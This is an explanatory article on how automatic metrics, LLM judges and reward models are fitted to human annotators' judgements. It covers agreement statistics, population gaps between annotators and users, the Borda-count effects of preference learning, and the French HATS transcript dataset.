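# Automatic metrics fitted to one group's judgements: whether they generalise, and the fairness risks of optimising for them

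## How an automatic metric is fitted to human judgements

An automatic metric is a program that scores the output of another system without asking a person each time. Developers use such metrics to compare systems that transcribe speech, translate text, synthesise voices or answer questions, and sometimes to train them. One of the oldest is word error rate (WER), the standard measure in speech recognition. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words in a correct reference transcript. If someone says "the train leaves at nine" and the system writes "the train leaves at night", one word in five is wrong and the WER is 20%. The WER is also 20% if the system writes "a train leaves at nine", an error most readers would hardly notice.

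Human-aligned evaluation tries to close such gaps by choosing or training metrics so that their scores agree with people's judgements. Researchers build or check a metric using ratings or choices from people called annotators, or raters. These annotators are usually few and usually speak one or two languages, but the metric then represents a much larger target population, normally everyone who uses the system. Whether it also matches the judgements of people who were not asked is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how researchers fit the metric.

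### Why people use automatic scores

Even the people who build metrics regard human evaluation as more reliable. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google Translate, says that strong new models now appear every month and that human studies are too slow and expensive to test them all. The organisers of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, face a similar constraint. In 2025 they first ranked the entries by automatic metrics so that participants could write their papers, and announced that a human ranking would replace this one (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*).

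Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, set out the trade-off formally. Let X₁ and X₂ be two systems' outputs on the same input, and Y₁ and Y₂ their human scores. The aim is to estimate the expected difference, δ = E[Y₁ − Y₂]. If people score both outputs for L inputs, the average difference is an unbiased estimate of δ with variance Var(Y₁ − Y₂)/L, which is large when L is small. A metric F can score outputs for M inputs, where M can be many thousands, so the variance of its estimate, Var(F(X₁) − F(X₂))/M, is nearly zero. But that estimate converges on the expected difference in metric scores, which need not equal δ, and adding inputs does not reduce this bias. The notation also gives each output a single human score, without specifying whose score it is.

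### From outputs to a fitted metric

Fitting starts with a collection of outputs, typically from several systems working on the same inputs. Researchers can rarely afford to have people judge all of them, so they select a subset. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters used for WMT's 2025 test of metrics. An automatic estimator picked source texts that are hard to translate, and people evaluated only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently. The second filter spares annotators from scoring near-identical translations. Such selection also means that the error sample, the set of system errors that annotators see, may differ from the errors that users meet.

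The annotators then give ratings or make choices. Three rating schemes are common in translation. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters score each translation from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, and a formula usually adds 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. A sentence with one major and two minor errors would score 7, and lower scores are better. In error span annotation, raters mark the errors and then set the overall score themselves. For *HATS* (2026, first presented in 2023), Bañeras Roux, Wottawa and colleagues instead showed French readers a correct transcript and two faulty ones, and recorded which faulty one each reader preferred. Pairwise choices avoid the problem that one rater's 60 may be another's 80, but they do not record how bad the rejected transcript was.

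Next, researchers reduce the answers to one value per item, by averaging or by majority vote. If five of seven annotators prefer transcript A, a majority vote makes A the human choice for that item and discards the two dissenting answers. Some researchers also report results on a consensus subset, the items on which all annotators, or a stated share of them, gave the same answer. With a threshold of 70%, the subset includes items with a five-to-two vote (71%) but not those with a four-to-three vote (57%). Finally, researchers select or train the metric that agrees best with the per-item values.

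### What "agrees" means

For pairwise choices, the usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons in which the metric's choice matches that of most annotators. Random guessing would give about 50%.

For ratings, the usual measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation ignores constant differences, so two annotators can correlate perfectly while one scores systematically higher, as James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*. For example, if one annotator rates three items 50, 60 and 70 and another rates them 70, 80 and 90, the correlation is 1 even though their scores differ by 20 points on every item.

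Researchers compute the correlation between metric and human scores at two levels. At the item level, which translation researchers call the "segment level", they compare the scores for individual outputs. At the system level, they first average each system's scores and then compare the averages. The two correlations can differ sharply, as an invented example with two systems and four sentences shows.

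| Sentence | Human score, system A | Human score, system B | Metric score, system A | Metric score, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Average | 75 | 65 | 75 | 67.5 |

The metric correctly places system A ahead overall, but it picks the wrong translation for three of the four sentences, and its correlation with the human scores across the eight outputs is about −0.19. This is possible because errors on single items can cancel out in an average. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a survey of comparisons between metrics and human judgements, reports that metrics generally do better at the system level than on sentences, and that the published correlations are too inconsistent to be conclusive. The item level deserves more attention in questions of fairness than it tends to get, because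 a metric can do well at the system level and still make large errors on the items that matter to a minority of users.

Many translation researchers now prefer pairwise accuracy to correlation. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) defines pairwise accuracy as how often the metric identifies the better of two translations or systems. A "soft" version for systems also compares the confidence levels of the metric's and the humans' verdicts.

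Inter-annotator agreement is how consistent the annotators are with one another. The plain percentage of matching answers overstates agreement when one answer dominates, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people each call eight of ten transcripts acceptable, and give the same verdict on eight of the ten. Then Pₒ is 0.8 and Pₑ is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is only about 0.38. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.

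Low agreement may reflect vague instructions, poor training or a question on which people differ, and James cautions against treating all of it as noise. High agreement is no evidence of how anyone outside the group would judge. With the intraclass correlation, a statistic for continuous ratings, the analyst has to choose between versions that treat the raters as a random sample from a larger population and versions that treat them as the only raters of interest. The random-sample assumption does not fit volunteers who answered an online call well.

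### Three degrees of fitting

The loosest form of fitting uses human judgements only to choose among metrics whose formulas stay fixed. Researchers score the same outputs with WER and several alternatives, compare each metric's scores with the annotators' answers, and recommend the one that agrees best. Bañeras Roux and colleagues did this with French transcripts and found that metrics that compare meanings generally agreed with readers more often than WER did.

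Training a metric on human ratings adjusts its internal parameters. Juraska and colleagues built MetricX-25 from Gemma 3, a general language model with 12 billion parameters. They first trained it to predict standardised direct-assessment scores that WMT had gathered between 2015 and 2023, averaged for each segment. In a second stage, they mixed those scores with MQM scores from 2020 to 2023 and some artificial examples of bad translations. They also used human ratings for selection, keeping the version that agreed best with scores from 2024.

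The third method uses an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or compare outputs in place of a person. Developers need no human ratings for training and use them, if at all, to check the judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, observe that many studies never explicitly measure whether the model and people agree. Their procedure compares the judge with at least three annotators on 50 to 100 items and tests whether it represents the group as well as a randomly chosen member would. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one model passed.

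*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports a typical check of a judge against human annotators. The judge matched six annotators on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71), while pairs of humans matched on 88.9% (κ = 0.76). Similarly, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), κ between the judge and five experts was 0.77 to 0.84, within the range of the experts' agreement with each other. These are good results, and they support the conclusion that each judge could replace one of the raters in its own study. Other raters might have set a different standard. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise, and that a judge can give highly repeatable scores that correlate only weakly with a human panel's.

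Testing several models as judges and keeping the best is again a form of selection. *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports results for ten models on the French transcripts. Their agreement with the readers on the unanimous items ranged from 50% to 94%. Anyone who chooses the top model from these results has fitted the choice to the same French readers.

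WMT's 2025 results do not show that a closer fit produces a better metric. Lavie and colleagues tested all three kinds against the same human ratings. The scores below are accuracies averaged over 14 language pairs. Systems are scored with soft pairwise accuracy, and segments with a version of accuracy that allows for ties.

| Metric | How it is tied to human ratings | System level | Segment level |
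|---|---|---|---|
| chrF (shared character sequences) | fixed formula | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| YiSi-1 (similarity of meaning) | fixed formula | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| COMET-22 | trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | prompted LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |

The LLM judges, which newer models have since superseded, were best at ranking systems and worst at ranking individual translations. The trained metrics, strong in earlier years, fell behind plain formulas at both. Lavie and colleagues call the result for individual translations surprising and leave the cause open, but they point to harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages. If these changes are the cause, part of what the trained metrics had learned was specific to the older test material. Prompted judges can rank systems well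 without being large. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters beat traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models at this task.

### The concern in the HATS ethics statement

Bañeras Roux and colleagues wanted to evaluate transcription in a way that follows human perception more closely than WER does. In their ethics statement, they note that transcript quality is subjective and warn that if developers optimise systems to match only the perception of the people studied, the result "could be inequitable if this perception does not generalize" to everyone else. They do not test this possibility. The warning covers several separate risks, and evidence on one may be of little help in judging the others.

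One risk is that the annotator population, the group from which the annotators come, differs from the target population in age, education, hearing, dialect or expertise. The French readers were 143 online volunteers with an average age of 34. MetricX-25 was trained on ratings from both non-experts and professional translators, and neither group is obviously representative of the people who read machine translations.

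Even a perfectly representative panel of annotators could produce a misleading metric if the errors they judged were unusual. Bañeras Roux and colleagues acknowledge that they chose errors by strict criteria, and that the errors are not necessarily representative or the most common. The same doubt applies to the filters at WMT.

The language of the judgements also matters. HATS notes that its findings may be specific to French. Multilingual training data covers some languages better than others. To train MetricX-25, Juraska and colleagues had direct-assessment scores for nearly 50 language pairs but professional MQM scores for only seven, so the metric extrapolates for any other pair.

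Developers can also use an automatic metric to train systems, just as they use a reward model, which is trained on human preferences and then scores another model's output during training. Some translation systems at WMT in 2025 were tuned this way, and Lavie and colleagues warn practitioners against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training. The inequity that the HATS statement describes arises mainly at this stage, when a mismatch between annotators and users affects the output that users receive, rather than only the measurement of it.

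The nearest broad evidence on how often researchers examine such assumptions concerns benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They looked at construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark had construct validity. Creators used convenience sampling, which means taking test items from whatever data are readily available, for all of their items in 12.3% of cases and for some of them in another 27.0%. Random sampling played some role in 17.1%, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

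These figures describe how researchers choose test items, so they are more directly relevant to the error sample than to the choice of annotators. The review also left out benchmarks that require audio. Most of the benchmarks it covered score answers by exact match, while 17.1% used LLM judges and 13.0% used human ratings. Coding the articles involved judgement, and chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 on 46 articles that two experts reviewed independently. When a benchmark relies on human raters, Bean and colleagues recommend that its creators describe the raters' demographics, try to reduce bias in recruitment and instructions, and check whether groups of raters differ in meaningful ways.

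## When one group's judgements can stand for another's: the theory

Only some disagreements between groups make a metric misleading outside the group that supplied its ratings. Simple algebra shows which ones do, and why collecting more ratings often does not help.

### The fitting error and the population gap

Suppose the annotators belong to groups, for example by age, hearing or dialect. Let r_g(x) be the mean rating that group g gives to output x, and let w_g be the group's share of the annotators. The mean over all annotators is then

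r̄(x) = Σ_g w_g r_g(x).

A metric m trained on the pooled ratings estimates r̄(x). For the members of one group, h, a good metric would match r_h(x) instead. Adding and subtracting r̄(x) splits the metric's error for this group into two parts:

m(x) − r_h(x) = [m(x) − r̄(x)] + [r̄(x) − r_h(x)].

The first bracket is the fitting error, the difference between the metric and the average it estimates. The second is the population gap, the difference between that average and group h's view. In an invented example, group 1 gives an output 80 points, group 2 gives it 50, and 90% of the annotators belong to group 1, so the pooled mean is 77. If the metric gives the output 75, the fitting error is −2 for both groups, but the population gap is −3 for group 1 and +27 for group 2. The metric is therefore 5 points too low for group 1 and 25 points too high for group 2.

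With two groups, the population gap for group h equals (1 − w_h) times the difference between the other group's mean and group h's mean. Here the gap is 0.9 × 30 = 27. The gap is large when a group's mean is far from the other group's and few of the annotators belong to that group.

More ratings reduce the fitting error, because they make the estimate of r̄(x) more precise and give the metric more examples. But if they come from the same mix of people, they don't change the population gap, and checking the metric against further ratings from that pool doesn't reveal it. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to compare LLM judges with human annotators, notes that a judge can pass when compared with the whole pool without being aligned with a smaller group in it.

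Survey research offers a measured example. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three American surveys with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. A more carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. Bradley and colleagues write the error of a sample mean as

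error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The remaining factor, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. Even a tiny ρ matters. In a population of 250 million of whom half have had the vaccine, a sample of 250,000 with a ρ of only 0.01 misses the truth by about 16 points. In April 2021 the Facebook survey estimated national uptake no better than a simple random sample of ten people would have.

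In their reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), the survey's operators accepted that it had overestimated vaccination, but argued that no single number can summarise whether a survey suits every purpose. The objection is fair and applies to metrics too, since the same population gap may make a metric unsuitable for one use but not for another. Still, a larger dataset is a poor substitute for judgements from the relevant groups. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), some models trained on small datasets labelled by raters from those groups outperformed models trained on larger datasets labelled by randomly assigned annotators.

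Developers often want a metric to represent all their users rather than one group. If group g makes up a share v_g of the users, the population gap becomes Σ_g (w_g − v_g) r_g(x). The gap is zero when the annotators have the same mix of groups as the users, or when all groups give the output the same mean rating. A developer who cannot achieve the right mix can try to correct for the mismatch afterwards by giving the groups of annotators new weights, which is called reweighting.

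This formula assumes that annotators from a group judge as users from that group do. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) state this assumption formally. They require P(Y | W) to be the same among annotators as in the target population, where Y is a rating and W is the recorded traits of the rater and the output. This may not hold if the only rater traits recorded are age and gender. A 70-year-old who volunteers for an online listening test may hear synthetic speech differently from one who would never volunteer. Guerdan and colleagues also allow for raters who abandon the task, for instance because the content upsets them, and for rated outputs that differ from the ones users will encounter.

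### A stricter group and a group with a different order

The gap matters least when one group is simply stricter than the other. In the invented ratings below, group 2 rates every output 15 points lower than group 1 does, and 90% of the annotators again come from group 1.

| Output | Group 1 | Group 2 | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 65 | 78.5 |
| B | 65 | 50 | 63.5 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 48.5 |

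Everyone puts the outputs in the same order, so a metric that estimates the pooled mean ranks them correctly for both groups. However, a developer who sets a pass mark of 60 will release outputs A and B, although group 2 would accept only A. Differences in strictness do not affect pairwise choices, but those choices cannot be used to set a pass mark.

Strictness that varies with quality, however, can change which system a group prefers. Suppose group 1 rates two transcripts from system A at 70 each, and two from system B at 90 and 40. It prefers system A on average, by 70 to 65. Group 2 ranks the transcripts in the same order but is harsher on any that fall short of excellent. It rates system A's transcripts at 40 each and system B's at 90 and 30, so it prefers system B on average, by 60 to 40. A metric fitted to group 1's ratings can therefore rank every transcript correctly for group 2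 and still give the higher average to the system that group 2 rates lower.

Psychologists who study ratings estimate strictness as a separate quantity. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a many-facet Rasch model, which expresses the odds that a rater chooses one answer rather than the next lower one as

log odds = θ − δ − α − τ.

In Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hate speech, θ is how hateful a comment is, δ the difficulty of the survey question, α the rater's severity and τ the threshold for that answer. A rater with a higher α is less likely to call a given comment hateful. They fitted the model separately to annotations by people and by nine LLMs. The comments fell in nearly the same order on both scales, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the LLMs had a much higher threshold for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. These results suggest that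 the LLM scale could replace the human one for ranking comments by how hateful they are, but would be risky to use for removing every comment above a fixed human standard.

The standard model gives each rater a single severity across everything they rate. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) cautions that this may be unrealistic when raters treat some subjects differently from others. The size of an error in level is also a poor guide to whether the ranking is accurate. The Facebook survey overestimated vaccination in individual US states by 16 points on average in March 2021 and by at least as much in May. Yet Bradley and colleagues report that the rank correlation between the survey's ordering of the states and the official one rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May.

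When groups order outputs differently, the metric's rankings can fail as well as its pass marks. Suppose group 1 prefers output A to output B in 60% of comparisons, and group 2 does so in only 10%. If 90% of the annotators come from group 1, A wins:

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%.

If the users are split evenly between the groups, A loses heavily:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

The two outputs tie when group 1's share is exactly 80%, so the winner depends on whether group 1 makes up more or less than 80% of the annotators. Collecting more data from the same mix of annotators only makes the developer more confident in the wrong choice. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for A's share is about 52% to 58%, and with 100,000 it is about 54.7% to 55.3%. Both intervals exclude the 35% that A would get from users.

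Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, extend this reasoning to comparisons of many language models. They write the pooled margin of victory between any two models as a weighted sum of each group's margin. Because even small changes in the weights can alter the best mixture of models, they propose "robust lotteries" designed for a range of possible weights.

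### Whether a score means the same thing in two groups

Makers of psychological tests have long had to ask whether the same score means the same thing for different people. A score has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying level of a trait get the same expected score, whatever group they belong to. The usual test starts from a model of how people in group g answer a question:

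answer = ν_g + λ_g η + noise.

Here η is the underlying trait, such as life satisfaction. The loading, λ_g, is how strongly the answer responds to the trait. The intercept, ν_g, is the expected answer when η is zero, a point that analysts often set at the average. Researchers fit the model to several groups and check how much worse it fits when they force the parameters to be equal across groups. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

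| Level | What must be equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which questions measure the trait | the general structure, but not the scores |
| Metric | also the loadings | relationships, such as correlations |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | average scores |

Scores often reach the middle level, metric invariance, but not scalar invariance. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* found this when comparing Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples. Its correlations could be compared between the languages, but differences in average scores had to be interpreted with caution.

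For annotators, the intercept corresponds roughly to strictness. If only the intercepts differ, group 2 is harsher than group 1, but both groups' ratings change equally with quality. If configural invariance fails, the groups may be judging different qualities. For example, one group of readers might care mainly about correct names in a transcript and another about punctuation, so they might rank the same transcripts differently.

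*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) applied such a test to people who rated hate speech on several questions. Older and younger raters answered the questions in different patterns, as did raters with different personality traits. This is evidence that the differences were systematic, but it does not show what each group believed about hate speech or whether the groups would rank the same posts differently.

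Differential item functioning applies the same idea to one question at a time. A question functions differently if people of equal ability from two groups have unequal chances of answering it correctly. The comparison has to match people on ability because a group that knows less algebra would score lower even on a fair algebra question. The disadvantage can be uniform, meaning roughly the same at every level of ability, or non-uniform, meaning that it grows, shrinks or changes direction as ability increases.

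The equivalent test for an automatic metric compares outputs of equal quality. Suppose readers find the transcripts of two dialects equally good, but the metric scores one dialect's transcripts 10 points lower. The metric functions differently for the two dialects. If the penalty is always 10 points, a developer can add 10 points back. If it affects only difficult recordings, a constant correction will overrate the easy ones. If readers find one dialect's transcripts worse, a lower score may be accurate.

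It is difficult to decide who should determine that two transcripts are equally good. If all the readers come from one group, the test assumes that group's standard and cannot detect a population gap. Researchers therefore need judgements from each group they want the metric to represent. *AltRA-Test* proposes running its comparison separately within each group and requiring a judge to pass in all of them, or in those that matter for the purpose. This requires several annotations of every item from each group, which many datasets lack.

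### Preference learning as a vote

The metric discussed so far estimates an average rating. Reward models usually learn from choices between two outputs, and averaging choices has different consequences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what happens when those choices depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the model. The annotator's identity is a common example, because developers typically pool everyone's choices anonymously.

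Standard preference learning gives each output a a score û(a) and assumes that people prefer a to b with probability

e^û(a) / (e^û(a) + e^û(b)).

This is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the observed choices as well as possible. If annotators disagree systematically, no single set of scores may fit them all, and training has to strike a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this compromise orders outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. For a set 𝒜 of outputs, the Borda count of a is

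BC(a) = (1/|𝒜|) Σ_b p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of people who prefer a to b. In words, it is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a to a randomly chosen output from the set. The learned score of a is higher than that of b exactly when its Borda count is higher.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the fit is as good as possible, an output with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. At that fit, each output's average predicted chance of winning equals its actual average chance, which is its Borda count, and the predicted chance rises with the output's score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a score for every output that can be adjusted independently. Real reward models have limited data and use the same parameters to calculate every score, so they only approximate this rule.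 The paper also describes a proof that simple linear reward models can rank an output below one that every annotator considers worse.

The effect on minorities depends on which outputs are being compared. With only two, the Borda count favours the one most annotators prefer, however strong anyone's preference is, so the 90/10 sample above would teach a reward model to score A higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If, to use invented numbers, the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of students who are poor and −1 point to each of the other 80%, including it is better on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2). But 80% of the choices go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave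 it out.

Least-squares regression on ratings would avoid this mistake, because with enough data it recovers the average value. This favours collecting ratings rather than choices, provided people use the rating scale in similar ways. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from pooled choices, even with unlimited data. They add that ignoring strong feelings is sometimes desirable, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

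With three or more outputs, the Borda count can also protect a minority. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The table leaves out each answer's comparison with itself, which does not affect the order.

| Answer | Share preferring it to each rival | Average | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 2 |
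| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

B, the minority's favourite and the majority's second choice, has the highest Borda count, although most people prefer A. Halpern and colleagues observe that Borda count tends to reward such broad acceptability. The usual criticism is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can instead harm minorities by smoothing away preferences that are rare but important.

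The protection in this example is fragile. If the developer leaves C out of the answers, A beats B by 60% to 40%. The choice of outputs to compare can therefore decide which group gets its way, even if the annotators are perfectly representative. Reducing each comparison to a majority vote before training also makes A the winner. Halpern and colleagues explain that this common step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. Discarding dissenting answers can thus remove the minority's influence on the result.

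Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive a minimum size for the mismatch between a pooled reward model and one fitted to a single group u. If φ* and φ_u* are the parameters of the two models, then

‖φ* − φ_u*‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D.

Here η_u is the group's share of the annotators, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe an output. The result applies only when ε is positive. The bound does not depend on the number of comparisons because it describes models fitted to unlimited data. As in the two-group calculation earlier, the factor 1 − η_u grows as the group's share shrinks.

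### When raters differ mostly by chance

A narrow group of annotators can still produce a good metric. Suppose each person's rating of an output is a value common to everyone plus individual noise from inattention, mood or uncertainty about the scale. If the noise averages zero in every group, all groups have the same mean rating and the population gap is zero. Only the fitting error remains, and more ratings reduce it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 15 points, the mean of nine ratings has a standard error of 5 points, and the mean of 225 has a standard error of 1 point, whether the raters come from one town or the whole country.

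A similar result holds for choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks outputs by their average value if individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every output. The proof also requires a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform noise satisfy.

It matters that the noise is alike for all outputs. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a value between 0 and 1. Everyone agreed on values below 0.8, but from 0.8 upwards half the choices treated the option as worth twice its value and half as worth nothing. These divisive options still had the highest average value, but their Borda counts were only about 0.5, against almost 0.9 for an option just under 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda counts. Averaging away individual differences is therefore safest when no type of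 output divides people much more than the rest.

A developer cannot tell from disagreement rates alone whether such conditions hold. If 55% of answers favour transcript A, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or the annotators may form two firm camps. Asking each person the same question twice would help to tell these cases apart. People who choose at random with a 55% chance of picking A would repeat their answer about half the time, whereas members of firm camps would nearly always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues review related theoretical work showing that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish indifference from an even split, but that two can be enough to recover the mix of preferences under mild conditions.

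Even when people have lasting, opposing preferences, annotators and users do not differ overall if each preference is equally common in both groups. If 55% of people in every group prefer transcript A, any group will correctly identify it as the more popular one, although 45% of users will still get the transcript they like less.

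## A small dataset examined: French readers choosing between transcripts

HATS, the French dataset whose ethics statement raises the concern about inequity, is small enough to examine closely. Its agreement rates depend heavily on which errors the readers saw, how the researchers treated ties and how many items they collected. These factors matter even before considering whether other readers would have made the same choices.

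### How the readers made their choices

Bañeras Roux and colleagues ran ten speech recognisers on about ten hours of manually transcribed French radio and television. Eight were neural systems that turn sound into text in one step, and two were of an older design. They used the output to build 1,000 items, each containing a reference transcript and two faulty ones from different recognisers.

The 143 volunteers were fluent in French and had an average age of 34 (standard deviation 13.5 years). Each judged 50 items in about 15 minutes, which gave 7,150 choices, with at least seven per item. For each item, they read the three transcripts and clicked on the better of the two faulty ones, which appeared in random order. They heard no audio and could not rate the two as equal. The instructions were minimal, so readers decided for themselves what makes a transcript good. That suits a study of perception,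 but two readers who chose differently may have had different uses for a transcript in mind.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, which means that two readers of the same item agreed about 73% of the time. With two possible answers, about half of all pairs of answers would match by chance, and (0.73 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.46. The table roughly reconstructs the votes from the published agreement levels. It treats every item as having exactly seven votes, which is true of at least 850 of them, and also shows the shares that coin flips would produce.

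| Vote | Share of items in HATS | Share expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 0 | 37% | 2% |
| 6 to 1 | 23% | 11% |
| 5 to 2 | 22% | 33% |
| 4 to 3 | 18% | 55% |

The readers clearly shared some preferences, but at least two of the seven disagreed with the majority on about 40% of the items. The vote counts do not show whether these disagreements were random or came repeatedly from the same kind of reader.

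### Word errors, character errors and differences in meaning

In one HATS item the reference is "encore du rock" ("more rock"). One recogniser produced "corps du rock" ("body of rock") and another produced "encore du rok". Each got one word in three wrong, so both have a WER of 33%. Such ties are common when references are short. Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors* that a three-word reference allows only four values of WER unless the recogniser adds words.

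Character error rate applies the same formula to characters. Turning "encore" into "corps" takes four edits, while turning "rock" into "rok" takes one. The reference has 14 characters including spaces, so the character error rates are 29% and 7%. The metric separates the two transcripts, but it still measures spelling, so a one-letter error that reverses the meaning of a sentence raises the rate less than a long but harmless error.

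SemDist, short for "semantic distance", is an attempt to compare meanings. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Distance*, proposed it at Facebook. A language model converts the reference and the automatic transcript into two lists of numbers, called embeddings. Texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions, and SemDist measures the angle between them:

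SemDist = 1 − (e_ref · e_hyp) / (‖e_ref‖ ‖e_hyp‖),

where e_ref is the embedding of the reference and e_hyp that of the transcript. If the embeddings were (3, 4) and (4, 3), SemDist would be 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. Real embeddings are much longer, with 768 numbers in this case. For the reference "This is a cat", WER is 25% for both "This is the cat" and "This is a cap", but SemDist is 0.0077 for the first and 0.0157 for the second.

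Kim and colleagues designed SemDist for voice assistants rather than readers. In one experiment they artificially altered errors so that SemDist fell while WER stayed at 6.16%. Software then identified the speaker's intention correctly in 96.2% of requests, up from 94.6%. This suggests that SemDist captures something useful that WER misses, but the experiment doesn't show what people prefer to read.

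Bañeras Roux and colleagues tested SemDist with six sets of embeddings, alongside several other metrics. BERTScore also uses embeddings but compares the transcripts word by word. Phoneme error rate counts errors in the sounds of the words, which a program derives from the spelling.

### Ties and deliberately hard pairs

The table shows agreement with the majority of readers on the 371 unanimous items and on all 1,000. The half-credit columns are recalculated from the published, rounded percentages and do not appear in the HATS paper.

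| Metric | Unanimous items, published | Unanimous items, half credit for ties (own calculation) | All items, published | Ties, all items | All items, half credit for ties (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 63% | 74.5% | 49% | 28% | 63% |
| Character error rate | 77% | 85.5% | 60% | 22% | 71% |
| Phoneme error rate | 80% | 87% | 64% | 17% | 72.5% |
| BERTScore, best version | 84% | 84% | 70% | 1% | 70.5% |
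| SemDist, best version | 90% | 90% | 73% | 0% | 73% |
| SemDist, worst version | 65% | 65% | 59% | 0% | 59% |

On the published figures, WER does no better than chance on the full set. However, the researchers chose pairs that they expected to be difficult. In some pairs, WER or character error rate was equal while other metrics differed, and in others, two metrics ranked the transcripts in opposite orders. The researchers also counted every tie as a failure, reasoning that people had been able to choose. WER was tied on 28% of the items, so the highest score it could have achieved was 72%.

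Giving half credit for a tie is equivalent to breaking it with a coin toss. For WER on the full set, this gives 49% + 28%/2 = 63%. The rule makes comparisons fairer because, without it, adding a tiny random number to each WER score would remove the ties and raise the expected agreement from 49% to 63%, although the metric would contain no new information.

With half credit, SemDist's lead over character error rate on the full set shrinks from 13 points to 2, and its lead over phoneme error rate shrinks from 9 points to half a point. Character error rate now equals or beats eight of the nine versions of BERTScore and SemDist. Word error rate still matches these readers' choices poorly, and the best version of SemDist still leads on the unanimous items. But the evidence that matching the readers requires embeddings is much weaker than it appears in the published table.

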